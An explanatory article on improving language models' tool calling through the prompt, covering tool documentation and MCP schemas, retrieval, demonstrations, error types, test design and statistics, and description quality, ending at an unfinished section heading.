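# Improving language-model tool use through the prompt: retrieved documentation, demonstrations and a little human work

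## How a language model calls a tool, and what the prompt can change

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Because it produces only text, it cannot by itself look up this week's house prices, book a train or change a cell in a spreadsheet. Developers therefore give the model tools, which are functions outside the model, such as commands or web APIs (application programming interfaces, the sets of functions that one piece of software offers to others). To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is text consisting of the tool's name and its arguments, and a program then runs the tool.

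Some tools are so common that a model's training data will contain thousands of examples of their use, but many are not, such as a company's internal booking system or an API released last month. To get a model to use an unfamiliar tool, a developer can train it further on examples or change its prompt. Changing the prompt costs less to try, works on models that only the vendor can retrain, and takes effect on the next request, but it is less obvious how much it can improve tool use.

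### From request to result

In *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models* (2023), Xu, Hong and colleagues at the AI company SambaNova built a tool that imitates house hunting, which makes a good running example. It has 15 functions. One sets the location, one chooses between buying and renting, twelve set criteria such as price, floor area and number of bedrooms, and the last, `search`, submits the search. A program must begin with the location and the choice of buying or renting, then set the criteria, and finish with `search`, or it fails.

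Suppose somebody wants a place to rent in Oakland with three bedrooms, for at most $4,000 a month. The right calls are:

```
API.set_location("Oakland")
API.set_buy_or_rent("rent")
API.set_num_beds(3)
API.set_max_price(4000)
API.search()
```

Nothing in the request mentions `set_max_price`, or the rule that `search` comes last. For an unfamiliar tool the obvious place to get these from is the tool documentation: the text that describes what a tool does and how to call it, including its name, a description and a schema of its parameters. The schema is the machine-readable part. It lists the arguments, their types, the values they may take and which of them the caller must supply. Current systems mostly write schemas in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. In that style, the documentation for one home-search function might look like this:

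```json
{
  "name": "set_buy_or_rent",
  "description": "Choose between homes for sale and homes to let. Call it after set_location and before setting any criteria.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "mode": { "type": "string", "enum": ["buy", "rent"] }
    },
    "required": ["mode"]
  }
}
```

A matching tool call names the function and fills in the argument:

```json
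{ "name": "set_buy_or_rent", "arguments": { "mode": "rent" } }
```

The `enum` line limits the argument to two values, so a program can reject "lease" before running anything. The rule about order has to go into the description, in ordinary English, because a schema covers the arguments of one function and can't specify the order of calls to several functions.

Around the call sits a loop, which in OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, has five steps:

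1. The program sends the model the user's request together with the documentation of the available tools.
2. The model writes one or more tool calls.
3. The program reads the name and arguments out of each call and runs the function.
4. The program sends a second request with the tool's output added to everything that went before.
5. The model writes its final answer, or further calls, in which case the program goes back to the third step.

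The model itself never runs anything. Anthropic's guide for its Claude models, *How tool use works*, adds that the model never receives the code of a developer-defined tool, only the schema and any result that comes back. If the description of `set_max_price` doesn't specify whether the price is a monthly rent or a purchase price, the model can only guess, or make the call and look at the result.

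Seeing the result of a call often helps the model. When a call fails for a reason the model could fix, such as a date in the past, the usual practice now is to return the error message as the tool's output so that the model can correct its next call. The 2023 home-search test was stricter. Xu and colleagues had the model write the whole program in one go and ran it once, reasoning that actions in the real world often cannot be undone.

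### A common standard for connecting tools

The field names in the example above follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. Vendors' own interfaces use slightly different names for the same information. OpenAI's puts the schema under `parameters`, and Anthropic's puts it under `input_schema`. Under MCP, whoever provides a tool sets up a server, and the application that contains the model acts as a client. The client sends a `tools/list` message to fetch the documentation of the available tools and a `tools/call` message to run one (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026).

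Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as open source in November 2024. A year later it donated the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block had founded together. By then, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had adopted MCP, and more than 10,000 public servers were running. When the project announced a new version in July 2026, it reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but the standard is plainly in wide use.

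The main consequence for the prompt is that the person who writes a tool's documentation often doesn't know the person who builds the application, and neither may know which model will read it. There is a smaller consequence for tools like the home search. The July 2026 version keeps no session between calls, so a server cannot assume that a `search` belongs with the `set_location` just before it. The recommended design is for an opening call to return an identifier, which the model then copies into every later call, and the documentation has to explain this too.

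### What comes from training and what comes from the prompt

Two things settle what a model writes: its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay as they are while the model is in use, and the prompt, which is all the text it reads for the request at hand. Xu and colleagues put this in a compact form. Slightly rearranged, the calls *C* for a goal *g* are

*C* = *A*(*g*, *R*(*g*, *D*), *O*)

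where *A* is the model, *D* the full documentation, *R* a retriever that picks out the part relevant to the goal, and *O* any further information in the prompt. If the task takes several rounds, the environment *E* runs each batch of calls and returns an observation, *O*ᵢ = *E*(*C*ᵢ), which goes into the prompt for the next batch. Fine-tuning, further training that changes the weights, alters *A*. A prompt-level fix alters only what stands inside the brackets.

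Training helps a model call even a tool that is new to it. Chat models now commonly come with training in tool use, as Hugging Face's *Tool use* notes, and OpenAI inserts tool documentation into the prompt in a syntax that its models have seen in training. The prompt for a current model therefore seldom has to explain what a tool call is, but it does have to explain the particular tool. For a few very common jobs, such as running shell commands and editing files, Anthropic has trained its models on the exact schemas that it publishes. Anthropic reports, without giving a figure, that Claude calls these tools more reliably than a custom tool that does the same work. If so, two equally well documented tools may not be equally easy for a model to use.

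Models with different weights can also respond differently to the same prompt. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives the example of a weather tool that requires a location and a user who asks only "What's the weather?" Claude Opus, the larger model, will usually ask for the missing location. Claude Sonnet may also ask, or may guess one, such as New York. A sentence in the prompt can shift this kind of behaviour. Anthropic suggests short instructions that make a model more or less inclined to call a tool before it answers.

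An early example of knowledge about tools going into the weights is the model that Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, made from GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion weights. They had the model insert possible calls to five tools, among them a calculator and a calendar, into ordinary web text. They ran every call and kept it only if

*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ *τ*

Here *L*⁺ measures how badly the model predicts the words that follow when it has both the call and the result, *L*⁻ is the lower of the same measure with no call and with the call but no result, and *τ* is a threshold. The researchers kept a call if its result made the next words appreciably easier to predict, then fine-tuned the model on the text with those calls left in. Afterwards the model needed no documentation in the prompt. When it wrote the symbol that precedes a result, the program paused it, ran the tool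 and pasted the result in.

Training tool use into the model is convenient when the model calls a tool, but adding a sixth tool would have required another dataset and another round of training, and so would changing one of the five. With documentation in the prompt, correcting a line is enough to correct the next call, but the model has to read the documentation again with every request, and the developer pays for it each time. OpenAI mentions fine-tuning as an option when there are many functions, the tasks are difficult, or the tool list takes up too many tokens.

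Tools also take up space in the context window, the limited amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can process at once. The window must hold the tool documentation, the standing instructions, the user's request, and every call and result so far. Anthropic's interface adds 286 tokens of its own instructions on Claude Opus 5.5 when a request includes any tool. That is trivial today, but in 2023 it would have filled a seventh of the 2,048-token window of LLaMA, Meta's open model. GPT-4's window was 8,192 tokens. Xu and colleagues could fit all 15 home-search functions into the prompts of that time, but only ten of the 108 functions for another task, operating Google Sheets.

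### Where the fixes come from

Three prompt-level fixes recur in work on tool use, and all three predate it. One is retrieval-augmented generation, which got its name from a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues and was originally a way to answer factual questions. A program searches a collection of documents and puts the most relevant passages into the prompt, and the model uses them to answer. For tool use, the collection is the tool documentation, and the aim is to show the model the ten functions that matter and leave out the other 98.

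Few-shot prompting became well known the same year, when Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI showed that GPT-3 could learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. In tool use, a worked example, or demonstration, pairs a request with the correct tool calls. One for the home search might pair a request for a flat in Seattle with the sequence of calls from `set_location` to `search`. This shows the model a sequence that follows the ordering rule, whether or not the documentation states the rule. Prompting with no demonstrations is called zero-shot.

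The system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the user's request. It comes from chatbots, where developers use it to set the manner of the replies. Xu and colleagues cite 2022 work on dialogue agents by Amelia Glaese and others as showing that it can do this. When a program is going to execute the output, even a friendly sentence of explanation around the calls can stop them from running, so developers typically instruct the model to write only the calls.

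Xu and colleagues asked whether simple techniques of this kind could make open models, whose weights anyone can download, competitive with GPT-4 at using tools. They wanted to do this with a practical amount of human supervision, meaning the work of writing examples and templates. They were motivated by companies' reluctance to send internal workflows to another firm's servers, and cited news reports from that year that Samsung had banned staff from using ChatGPT after a data leak and that JPMorgan had restricted it. The open models in the main comparison were LLaMA, StarCoder and CodeGen, which, like GPT-4, have long been superseded.

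In nearly all the tasks, every model received documentation as part of the baseline. The researchers added a retriever for demonstrations, a system prompt and, for the open models only, fine-tuning on examples that a program generated from templates. OpenAI did not yet offer the public a way to fine-tune GPT-4. The study therefore covers both prompt changes and training, and crediting a gain to either one requires looking at the runs in which the researchers applied them separately.

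The home-search task shows how little the researchers meant to rely on human effort. They wrote ten demonstrations for a task whose twelve optional criteria allow 4,096 combinations. No demonstration used the same combination of functions as any of the 100 test requests. They also left three of the criterion-setting functions out of the demonstrations, so that a model working from the prompt alone could learn of those three only from the documentation.

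## Testing the model to find out which errors it makes

If a model has the right documentation in its prompt and still gets the price limit wrong, better retrieval won't fix the error. The work therefore starts with running the model on the existing prompt, which usually contains little besides documentation, and counting the errors of each type.

### Writing the test

Test sets often have about 100 requests. Xu and colleagues used between 70 and 120 for each of their eight tools. Each request needs a known result that a program can check, such as the correct calls.

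Good test requests require the model to work something out. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* describes a request for a meeting with a given email address as a weak test. A stronger one asks for a meeting with Jane about the latest project, with the notes from the last planning meeting attached and a room reserved. For the home search, "rent, Oakland, three bedrooms, maximum $4,000" is weak in the same way. "Three of us are moving to Oakland, we each want our own room and we can't go over four thousand a month" is closer to what people type.

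The test should include some requests that need no tool. *ToolFailBench* (2026) includes such control tasks and penalizes the model for calling a tool on them. Without these tasks, a prompt that pushes the model to call a tool every time can seem to improve results with no drawback.

The test program should run the model's calls and check the results. For a weather service, Xu and colleagues ran the first line of the model's output that began with `curl`, a command that sends a web request, and compared the server's reply with the reply to the correct request. For spreadsheets, they checked the value and format of every cell. Comparing the text of the calls would have been simpler, but it counts harmless differences as errors, such as whether the program sets the price before or after the bedrooms in the home search.

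In *Beyond Task Success*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) took the same approach with 191 much longer tasks. They specified every acceptable result in advance and let the model reach one by any route. Some actions, however, can only be checked by comparing text. A picture can be deleted from a list of favourites only once, so Xu and colleagues compared the model's deletion call with the correct one word for word.

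Test requests also have to differ from the demonstrations by more than a detail such as the city name, or the model can pass by copying. Xu and colleagues managed to keep the two distinct for the home search but not for the weather service, because each weather request needs just one of nine functions and the demonstrations cover all nine.

Developers should keep a second set of requests unused until the end. Once they have reworded the prompt to fix failures on the first set, the score on that set will overstate how well the prompt works on new requests. Anthropic held back a separate set when it tuned its internal tools for Slack and Asana.

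### Three ways for a call to go wrong

Xu and colleagues sorted failures into three types, which the Oakland request can illustrate:

- **Wrong tool.** The model writes `API.set_min_price(4000)` where it needs `set_max_price`, or invents a function such as `API.set_bedrooms(3)`.
- **Wrong arguments.** The function is right and the value is not, as in `API.set_buy_or_rent("buy")` or `API.set_max_price(400)`.
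- **Output that cannot be run.** The model opens with "Sure, here is how to search for a flat", and the program stops at that sentence. In the home search, correct calls in the wrong order fail to run as well.

One answer can contain several kinds of error, so the count needs a rule. Xu and colleagues checked first for output that would not run, then for a wrong tool, then for wrong arguments, and recorded only the first error they found. Their figures for wrong arguments are therefore minimums, and fixing output that won't run may reveal wrong arguments.

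The boundaries between error types also vary from tool to tool. An invented function name crashes the home-search program, so under this rule it would count as output that cannot be run. The server still replies to an invented weather address, if only with an error message, so that mistake would count as a wrong tool. *ToolMATH* (2026) avoids the ordering problem by giving each failure every label that applies, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.

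### The breakdown in 2023 and now

The 2023 figures come from 100 weather requests, with documentation in the prompt and no demonstrations. The closest recent match is *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), which sorts the errors of 18 open models on 750 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool calling. Its categories are finer but roughly match the three types. In the table, invented names and unnecessary calls count as wrong tools, while wrong values, missing arguments and values of the wrong type count as wrong arguments. All figures are percentages of all requests.

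| Model | Failed | Wrong tool | Wrong arguments | Cannot be run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Weather service, 2023* | | | | |
| GPT-4 | 19 | 0 | 14 | 5 |
| LLaMA 30B | 61 | 22 | 32 | 7 |
| StarCoder | 68 | 22 | 23 | 23 |
| CodeGen 16B | 93 | 30 | 63 | 0 |
| *Berkeley requests, 2026* | | | | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.5 | 1.1 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.2 | 1.3 | 9.7 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 1.1 | 44.3 | 1.6 |

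In 2023, wrong arguments were the largest group of errors for GPT-4, LLaMA and CodeGen, while StarCoder's errors were evenly split. GPT-4 never picked the wrong weather function, but that is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar tool. It could also pick the right function without documentation, which Xu and colleagues took as a sign that it had seen the service in training.

Wrong arguments are also the most common error in the recent results, and the better open models now fail on about a tenth of requests. Models rarely chose the wrong tool, partly because they had only one function to choose from in 550 of the 750 cases. Llama 3.1 8B's errors were mostly values of the wrong type, such as text where the schema requires a number. A program can catch those errors before running anything, but it can't detect that a rent limit of 400 should have been 4,000.

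Qwen3 8B failed 84 of the 750 requests, and 59 of those failures were among the 150 requests that used Java or JavaScript functions. It got about 96% of the Python requests right. Because averages hide such differences, failures are worth sorting by function and kind of request as well as by type of error.

These results come from fairly small models handling single, tidy requests. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested large commercial models from 2025 on 256 conversations modelled on real user logs, with four tasks in each. GPT-5 got 49% of the tasks right. Redundant calls were its most common type of error, at 32% of failures. Faulty arguments made up 19% of failures, or about 9% of all tasks.

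Models also erred in opposite directions. Grok-4 seldom refused a task and often called the wrong tool, while an earlier Gemini model refused often and chose tools better. Most models did badly when they should have asked the user a question, and tended to call a tool instead. GPT-5, for example, handled 32% of such tasks correctly.

Testing single calls misses some of the failures that occur in longer tasks. *AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles in which the output of one tool feeds the next. Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model early in 2026, solved 90% of puzzles with five linked parts and 60% of those with 25. On puzzles with 20 parts, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82% of the parts right but finished only 60% of the puzzles.

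Newer models still have some of this trouble. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, completed 93% of the tasks with set procedures and 65% of those that required it to work out a strategy. In three failed runs by various models that they examined closely, the tools had returned sound information, but the model had attached it to the wrong thing. In one of these runs, the model measured the uphill direction of a slope and reported it as the downhill direction.

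Small models often fail much earlier, without calling any tool. In a sample of such failures, *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026) found that about 68% were plain-language answers with no call. The other 32% were malformed calls, such as `database_query` for a tool named `db_query_tool`.

### Finding the step that failed

The cause of a wrong tool call may lie in an earlier step. To trace it, a developer needs a log of the full prompt, the raw output, and every call with its result. The developer can then locate the fault by asking three questions.

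For the home search, the prompt always includes the tool the model needs, but for Google Sheets most functions had to be left out. If the retriever missed the needed function, the model would have had to guess, and the result would have looked just like a wrong-tool error. Retrieval can be tested without running the model by measuring recall at *k*, the share of the needed tools that a retriever puts among its first *k* results.

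A model can choose the right tools and still fail to complete the task. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (2026) scored tool choice and task completion separately, from 0 to 1. Tool choice scored between 0.61 and 0.67 across subject areas, while completion ranged from 0.20 in healthcare to 0.61 in industry. The paper attributes the failures to multi-step reasoning and to building the tools' arguments, but with tool-choice scores of about 0.6, wrong tools could also explain many of them.

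**Did the call run correctly?** Running without an error message is not enough. `API.set_max_price(400)` runs perfectly well and finds nothing in Oakland.

| Question | What the log contains | Fix to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Shown? | No documentation for the needed tool in the prompt | Better retrieval, or letting the model search for tools |
| Chosen? | The documentation is there, but the model calls another tool or invents one | Clearer names and descriptions, then demonstrations; fine-tuning if the errors persist |
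| Chosen? | No call where the request needs one, or a call where it needs none | An instruction on when to use tools |
| Run correctly? | Right tool, wrong or missing value | Units, formats and allowed values in the documentation; a demonstration |
| Run correctly? | Calls in the wrong order | The rule in the documentation; a demonstration that follows it |
| Run correctly? | Stray text, broken syntax or values of the wrong type | A system prompt, or output restricted to the schema |
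| Run correctly? | Correct calls, wrong final answer | Clearer tool results, a final check, or a stronger model |

Xu and colleagues gave a shorter list, with one remedy for each of their three error types. They recommended fine-tuning when the model chooses the wrong tool, demonstrations when it gives the wrong arguments and a system prompt when its output cannot be run. For wrong tool choices, the table puts clearer documentation before fine-tuning because documentation takes much less work to try.

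When the cause of an error is still unclear, a developer can correct one step by hand and rerun the rest. If adding the missing documentation fixes the call, the retriever was at fault. *SilentProbe* (2026) uses this method on live web services. When a model misspells a parameter name, the test program logs the error, corrects the name and reruns the call, so that a wrong name is never mistaken for a wrong value.

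Reading the raw output also catches faults that don't come from the model's judgement. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) classifies empty outputs separately because they typically occur when the program reaches its output-length limit before the model has written anything. Anthropic found in its logs that Claude was needlessly adding "2025" to web searches, and fixed this by improving the tool description.

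### How far the test lies from the demonstrations

Test requests kept separate from the demonstrations can still differ from them by a little or a lot. Xu and colleagues proposed a score for this difference, called API complexity, which measures how hard it would be for random changes to turn the functions in a demonstration into those a test request needs.

Start with the calls in the demonstration and toss a coin for each, to keep it or drop it. Then add each function that is still missing by drawing at random from the whole pool. The probability of arriving at exactly the right set is

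```
p(t | e, D) = (1/2)^|e| × (1/|D|)^|t \ e|
```

where |*e*| is the number of calls in the demonstration *e*, |*D*| is the number of functions in the pool, and |*t* \ *e*| is the number of calls that the test request *t* needs and the demonstration lacks.

In the worked example, the pool has 10 functions. The demonstration uses functions 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the test needs 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. A coin toss decides whether to keep each demonstrated function, so the probability of dropping function 3 and keeping the other three is (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. The probability of adding functions 5 and 6 is (1/10)² = 1/100, so the probability of getting all the changes right is 1/1600.

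The distance between the two is the logarithm of 1/*p*. The score for a whole task takes the distance from each test request to its nearest demonstration and averages over the requests:

```
S = average over t of [ minimum over e of log(1/p(t | e, D)) ]
```

Judging by the published scores, the logarithms are probably base 2. If so, the distance is |*e*| + |*t* \ *e*| × log₂|*D*|. In the worked example, it is 4 + 2 × 3.3, or about 10.6. For the Oakland request, a demonstration that covers everything except `set_max_price` has a distance of 4 + log₂15, or about 7.9. The home-search task as a whole scores 7.3, compared with 2.2 for the weather service and 11.1 for a trip-booking tool.

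The score doesn't reflect the order of calls, the values of arguments, or other sources of difficulty. For example, a simulated online shop has a difficulty score of zero because both of its functions appear in the demonstrations, yet GPT-4 got zero on the task itself.

On five tasks without that kind of difficulty, Xu and colleagues compared the ranking by complexity with the ranking by error rate. The rank correlation was 1.0 (an exact match) for LLaMA and CodeGen, 0.7 for StarCoder and 0.2 for GPT-4. Five tasks are very few, and GPT-4 was so close to perfect on four of them that the order of those four by error rate was mostly noise. The complexity score is more useful for finding gaps in the demonstrations, because a request far from every demonstration shows where adding one might help.

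### How much 100 requests can settle

A test on 100 requests is a sample of everything that users might ask, and another 100 would give a somewhat different score. If the model succeeds on a share *p* of *n* requests, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If the model succeeds on 80% of 100 requests, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.04, or about 8 points either way, so the true success rate could plausibly be from 72% to 88%. With 400 requests the margin falls to about 4 points, and with about 1,500 it falls to 2.

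By this measure, the difference between LLaMA's 61 failures and StarCoder's 68 on the 2023 weather test could be due to chance, but GPT-4's lead is too large for that. The hardest level of Guo and colleagues' puzzles has only 30 cases, so Claude Opus 4.6's 60% and GPT-5.4's 43% each have a margin of error of nearly 18 points.

Running the same test several times doesn't help much. Xu and colleagues ran everything three times and the scores rarely varied by more than a point, but this measures only the randomness in the runs, because all three used the same requests.

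Testing two prompts on the same requests makes it much easier to tell whether one is better, because most requests come out the same way under both and only the changes count. Suppose the old prompt succeeds on 80 of 100 requests and the new one on 88. If each prompt were tested on a separate set of 100 requests, the margin of error on the 8-point difference would be about 10 points, so the difference could easily be luck. If both were tested on the same set, the developer might find that the new prompt fixed nine requests and broke one. Equally good prompts would produce a split at least that lopsided only about 2% of the time.

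For the same reason, trying many rewordings and keeping the best can mislead. Of twenty rewordings that make no difference, one can be expected to pass a 5% significance test by luck, so the best one needs to be tested again on the requests held back at the start.

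## Writing documentation that the model can use

When a model calls the wrong tool or passes a wrong argument, rewriting the documentation is the easiest fix, and it should come before any work on retrieval. A retriever finds tools largely by matching the request against tool descriptions, so a tool with a vague description may never reach the prompt.

### What to put in a description

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares Anthropic's guidance with 15 other sources, from research articles to Reddit threads, and finds six recurring recommendations. A description should state the tool's purpose, explain when and how to use it, list its limitations, explain what each parameter means, be at least three or four sentences long and, where useful, include an example. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds return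 values, errors and side effects, since without a description of what a call returns, the model has to infer how to use the result.

Suppose the home search documented its upper price limit like this:

```json
{
  "name": "set_max_price",
  "description": "Sets price.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "value": { "type": "string" } }
  }
}
```

The schema would accept "4000", "$4,000", "4k" or "cheap". A better version might be:

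```json
{
  "name": "set_max_price",
  "description": "Set the highest price a home may have. Use it when the user gives a budget or an upper limit. For a lower limit, use set_min_price. Do not call it if the user has not mentioned price. Call it after set_buy_or_rent and before search. Returns the limit now in force.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "max_price_usd": {
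        "type": "integer",
        "minimum": 1,
        "description": "Whole US dollars. When renting, the monthly rent for the whole home, not per person. When buying, the full purchase price."
      }
    },
    "required": ["max_price_usd"]
  }
}
```

Each addition guards against a particular mistake. Mentioning `set_min_price` distinguishes the two functions a model is most likely to confuse. The integer type rules out "4k". Without the phrase "not per person", a model might take the limit of four thousand a month for the three people moving to Oakland and divide it by three. Lines that don't prevent a plausible mistake can be removed.

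Anthropic suggests writing documentation as if for a new colleague, which helps the author include things they know but have never written down, such as a special query format or how two records relate. It also recommends unambiguous parameter names, such as `user_id` instead of `user`.

Small omissions in a tool's description can lead a model to request far more data than it needs. Hasan and colleagues give the example of a Yahoo Finance server whose tool for historical share prices had a `period` parameter. The tool's description also mentioned using "start and end" instead, but didn't name those parameters or give a date format. In their scenario, a user asks what happened around last March, and the model falls back on `period` and fetches several years of prices. With another developer's version, which named `start_date` and `end_date` and specified the format yyyy-mm-dd, the model requested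 only the dates it needed.

Error messages are also documentation, and they take up no space until something goes wrong. Anthropic recommends messages that explain how to fix the call. A message like "max_price_usd must be a whole number, for example 4000" lets the model correct the call without guessing, unlike "Invalid input". The format of successful results also matters. Anthropic found that Claude made fewer things up when tools returned readable names, or even numbers counting from zero, instead of long random identifiers.

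### Documentation against demonstrations in 2023

In 2023, developers mostly showed a model how to use a new tool by putting a few demonstrations in the prompt. In *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models*, Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether documentation could replace the demonstrations. They mainly used gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, and varied the number of demonstrations and whether the prompt included documentation.

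The first tests used three existing benchmarks. ScienceQA has multiple-choice science questions, some with pictures, and came with seven tools. TabMWP has maths problems about tables, with nine tools. In NLVRv2, the model has to check a statement about a pair of images using 20 image functions. With documentation and no demonstrations, the model scored 79.9%, 92.7% and 63.4% respectively. Adding 10 to 16 demonstrations to the documentation made little difference.

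Some of these results are stronger evidence for documentation than others. On ScienceQA the model scored 78.3% with neither documentation nor demonstrations, which left little to gain. On TabMWP documentation clearly improved on the 84.1% the model scored with neither. On NLVRv2 documentation raised the score from zero to 63.4%, but 12 demonstrations without documentation reached 69.1%, so it is generous to say that documentation matched them. However, the score with demonstrations depended heavily on which ones the researchers chose. With two demonstrations, the NLVRv2 score averaged 43%, with a standard deviation of 16 points.

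The documentation also contained small examples. For NLVRv2, the researchers wrote the documentation themselves. The entry for a function that answers questions about an image ends with three sample calls, and the entry for another function shows a correct use beside an incorrect one. For ScienceQA, they also added a warning that the captioning tool could be inaccurate and was best avoided unless necessary. Hsieh and colleagues use "demonstration" for a whole request with its plan, so examples of single calls count as part of the documentation. Their result therefore supports good documentation with sample calls more than bare reference text.

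#### Two hundred renamed commands

The benchmarks had few tools, so Hsieh and colleagues built a larger test from 200 Google Cloud commands. They renamed the commands; for example, `gcloud compute create`, which starts a virtual machine, became `llmvm compute make`. Each of the 50 questions needed at least two commands. The documentation for all 200 commands didn't fit in the prompt, so they used a simple word-matching search to pick the ten most relevant pages, then cut the text to at most 600 words.

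They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of the model's commands that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of the needed commands that the model wrote:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If a question needs two commands and the model writes three, one of them correct, then *P* is 1/3, *R* is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. The table gives the average over the 50 questions and includes text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model.

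| In the prompt | text-davinci-002 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 5 demonstrations | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 10 demonstrations | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 15 demonstrations | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Documentation | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Documentation and 5 demonstrations | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Documentation and 10 demonstrations | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Documentation and 15 demonstrations | 0.35 | 0.42 |

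Demonstrations failed here because they left most of the commands uncovered. Even if each of 15 demonstrations used three different commands, they would cover only 45 of the 200. Demonstrations that cover a command may also leave out a less common option that a question needs. In one case, the demonstrations often included copying data but not the option for choosing a port. The model wrote `-P`, which is correct for `scp`, a standard Linux copying command, but wrong for this one. With the documentation in the prompt, it wrote `--port`.

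Renaming controls for what a model remembers from training. Google Cloud's manual has been on the web for years, and a model that had read it might have answered correctly whatever the prompt contained. That would have hidden the effect of the documentation, much as GPT-4's apparent familiarity with the weather service did in Xu and colleagues' test. Even with the new names, a model that knows how Google Cloud works still knows that messages need a topic before anyone can send them, and `make` is an easy guess for `create`. The researchers also left ordinary Linux commands such as `touch` unchanged, and they attribute to these most of the 0.13 that gpt-3.5-turbo scored from the question alone.

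With 50 questions, the margin of error on an average F1 is at most about 0.14 either way. The gap between 0.19 and 0.45 is too large to be luck, but the gap between 0.45 and 0.42 could be. Adding demonstrations to documentation did no visible good in this test, but the test doesn't show that it does harm. Even 0.45 wasn't a good score, because the model was still getting many of the commands wrong.

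Hsieh and colleagues also varied the length of the documentation by truncating it. Scores rose up to 600 words and fell beyond that, which they attributed to the models' difficulty with long texts. Some of the extra text was also clutter, because they had copied the pages from the web without removing terms of use and links. The 600-word peak comes from tests of two old models on these uncleaned pages, so it isn't a target for today's models.

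### How much detail to include

More recent studies have examined whether a fuller description is worth the space. Hasan and colleagues collected 856 tools from 103 MCP servers and had three language models grade each description from 1 to 5 on each of the six recommendations. They counted a description as flawed if its average grade on any recommendation was below 3. By that standard 97.1% were flawed, though the test is harsh because one low average out of six is enough to fail. More worryingly, 56% didn't state clearly what the tool was for.

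They then had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the descriptions to cover all six recommendations, and ran several models on tasks in areas such as finance and repository management. The median success rate rose by 5.85 percentage points, but the median number of steps rose by 67%, and one in six combinations of model and subject area did worse than before. For a developer who pays for each step, the gain may not be worth the added cost.

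The researchers removed parts of the descriptions in different combinations to find out which ones helped. No combination was best in every case, but some shorter descriptions worked about as well as the full ones. Removing the examples did not significantly hurt performance for any model in any subject area.

*When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (2025) reports contrary evidence. The researchers had models write code using software libraries and deleted or altered parts of the documentation in the prompt. The example code mattered most, while deleting the parameter list slightly improved the results. When an example conflicted slightly with the surrounding text, the models tended to follow the example.

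The most likely reason the two studies disagree is the schema, though neither tested this. An MCP tool always comes with a schema, so a model without examples can still read the parameter names and types there. A model writing library code has no separate schema, and a line of working code is a compact substitute. This explanation suggests putting names, types and allowed values in the schema, using the description for what the schema can't express, and adding an example where the format is hard to describe in words. Anyone who changes a tool should check its examples first, because a model may follow an outdated example over a corrected description. Some vendors now let developers attach examples to a tool's definition, and developers face the same choices with these as with other demonstrations.

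### Flaws in published descriptions

Wang and colleagues looked for flaws on a larger scale, in 10,831 public MCP servers. A language model compared each tool's description with its code and sorted the mismatches, and the researchers grouped the results into 18 kinds of flaw under four headings. They then measured how much the flaws under each heading affected a model's choice of tool. For ten kinds of server they wrote several descriptions of the same code, each good or bad in one respect, and gave GPT-4o mini 100 requests per server. They replaced the tools' names with random identifiers so that only the descriptions could influence the choice.

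| Quality | Common flaws, with number of cases | Chosen when good | Chosen when poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality (what the tool is for and when to use it) | Name shared with another tool (7,894); confusing purpose (3,572); no conditions for use (2,972) | 17.8% | 6.2% |
| Accuracy (agreement with the code) | Wrong meaning given for a parameter (3,449) | 15.9% | 7.1% |
| Completeness | No return values (3,093); no description of a parameter (1,285) | 14.3% | 8.4% |
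| Conciseness | Irrelevant detail (2,904) | 10.6% | 9.1% |

A clear statement of purpose mattered most, especially for short requests such as "Read file." The effect of completeness grew as requests became more detailed, from 3.6 points on the shortest requests to 8.3 on the most detailed. The paper reports the 1.5-point effect of conciseness as significant, but if each share comes from 1,000 requests, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

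The most common flaw is that tools share names. This does no harm while an application connects to a single server, but with several servers the model may have to choose among three tools called `search`. Anthropic's remedy is to prefix each tool's name with its service, as in `asana_search` and `jira_search`. It found that using a prefix or a suffix made a noticeable difference, but the better choice depended on the model, so both are worth testing.

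The test measured which description the model chose, and every tool ran the same code, so it doesn't show how many more tasks a model would complete with the better description. Some of the flaws must also cause failures, since a model that relies on a wrong description of a parameter will send a wrong value.

#### When tools overlap

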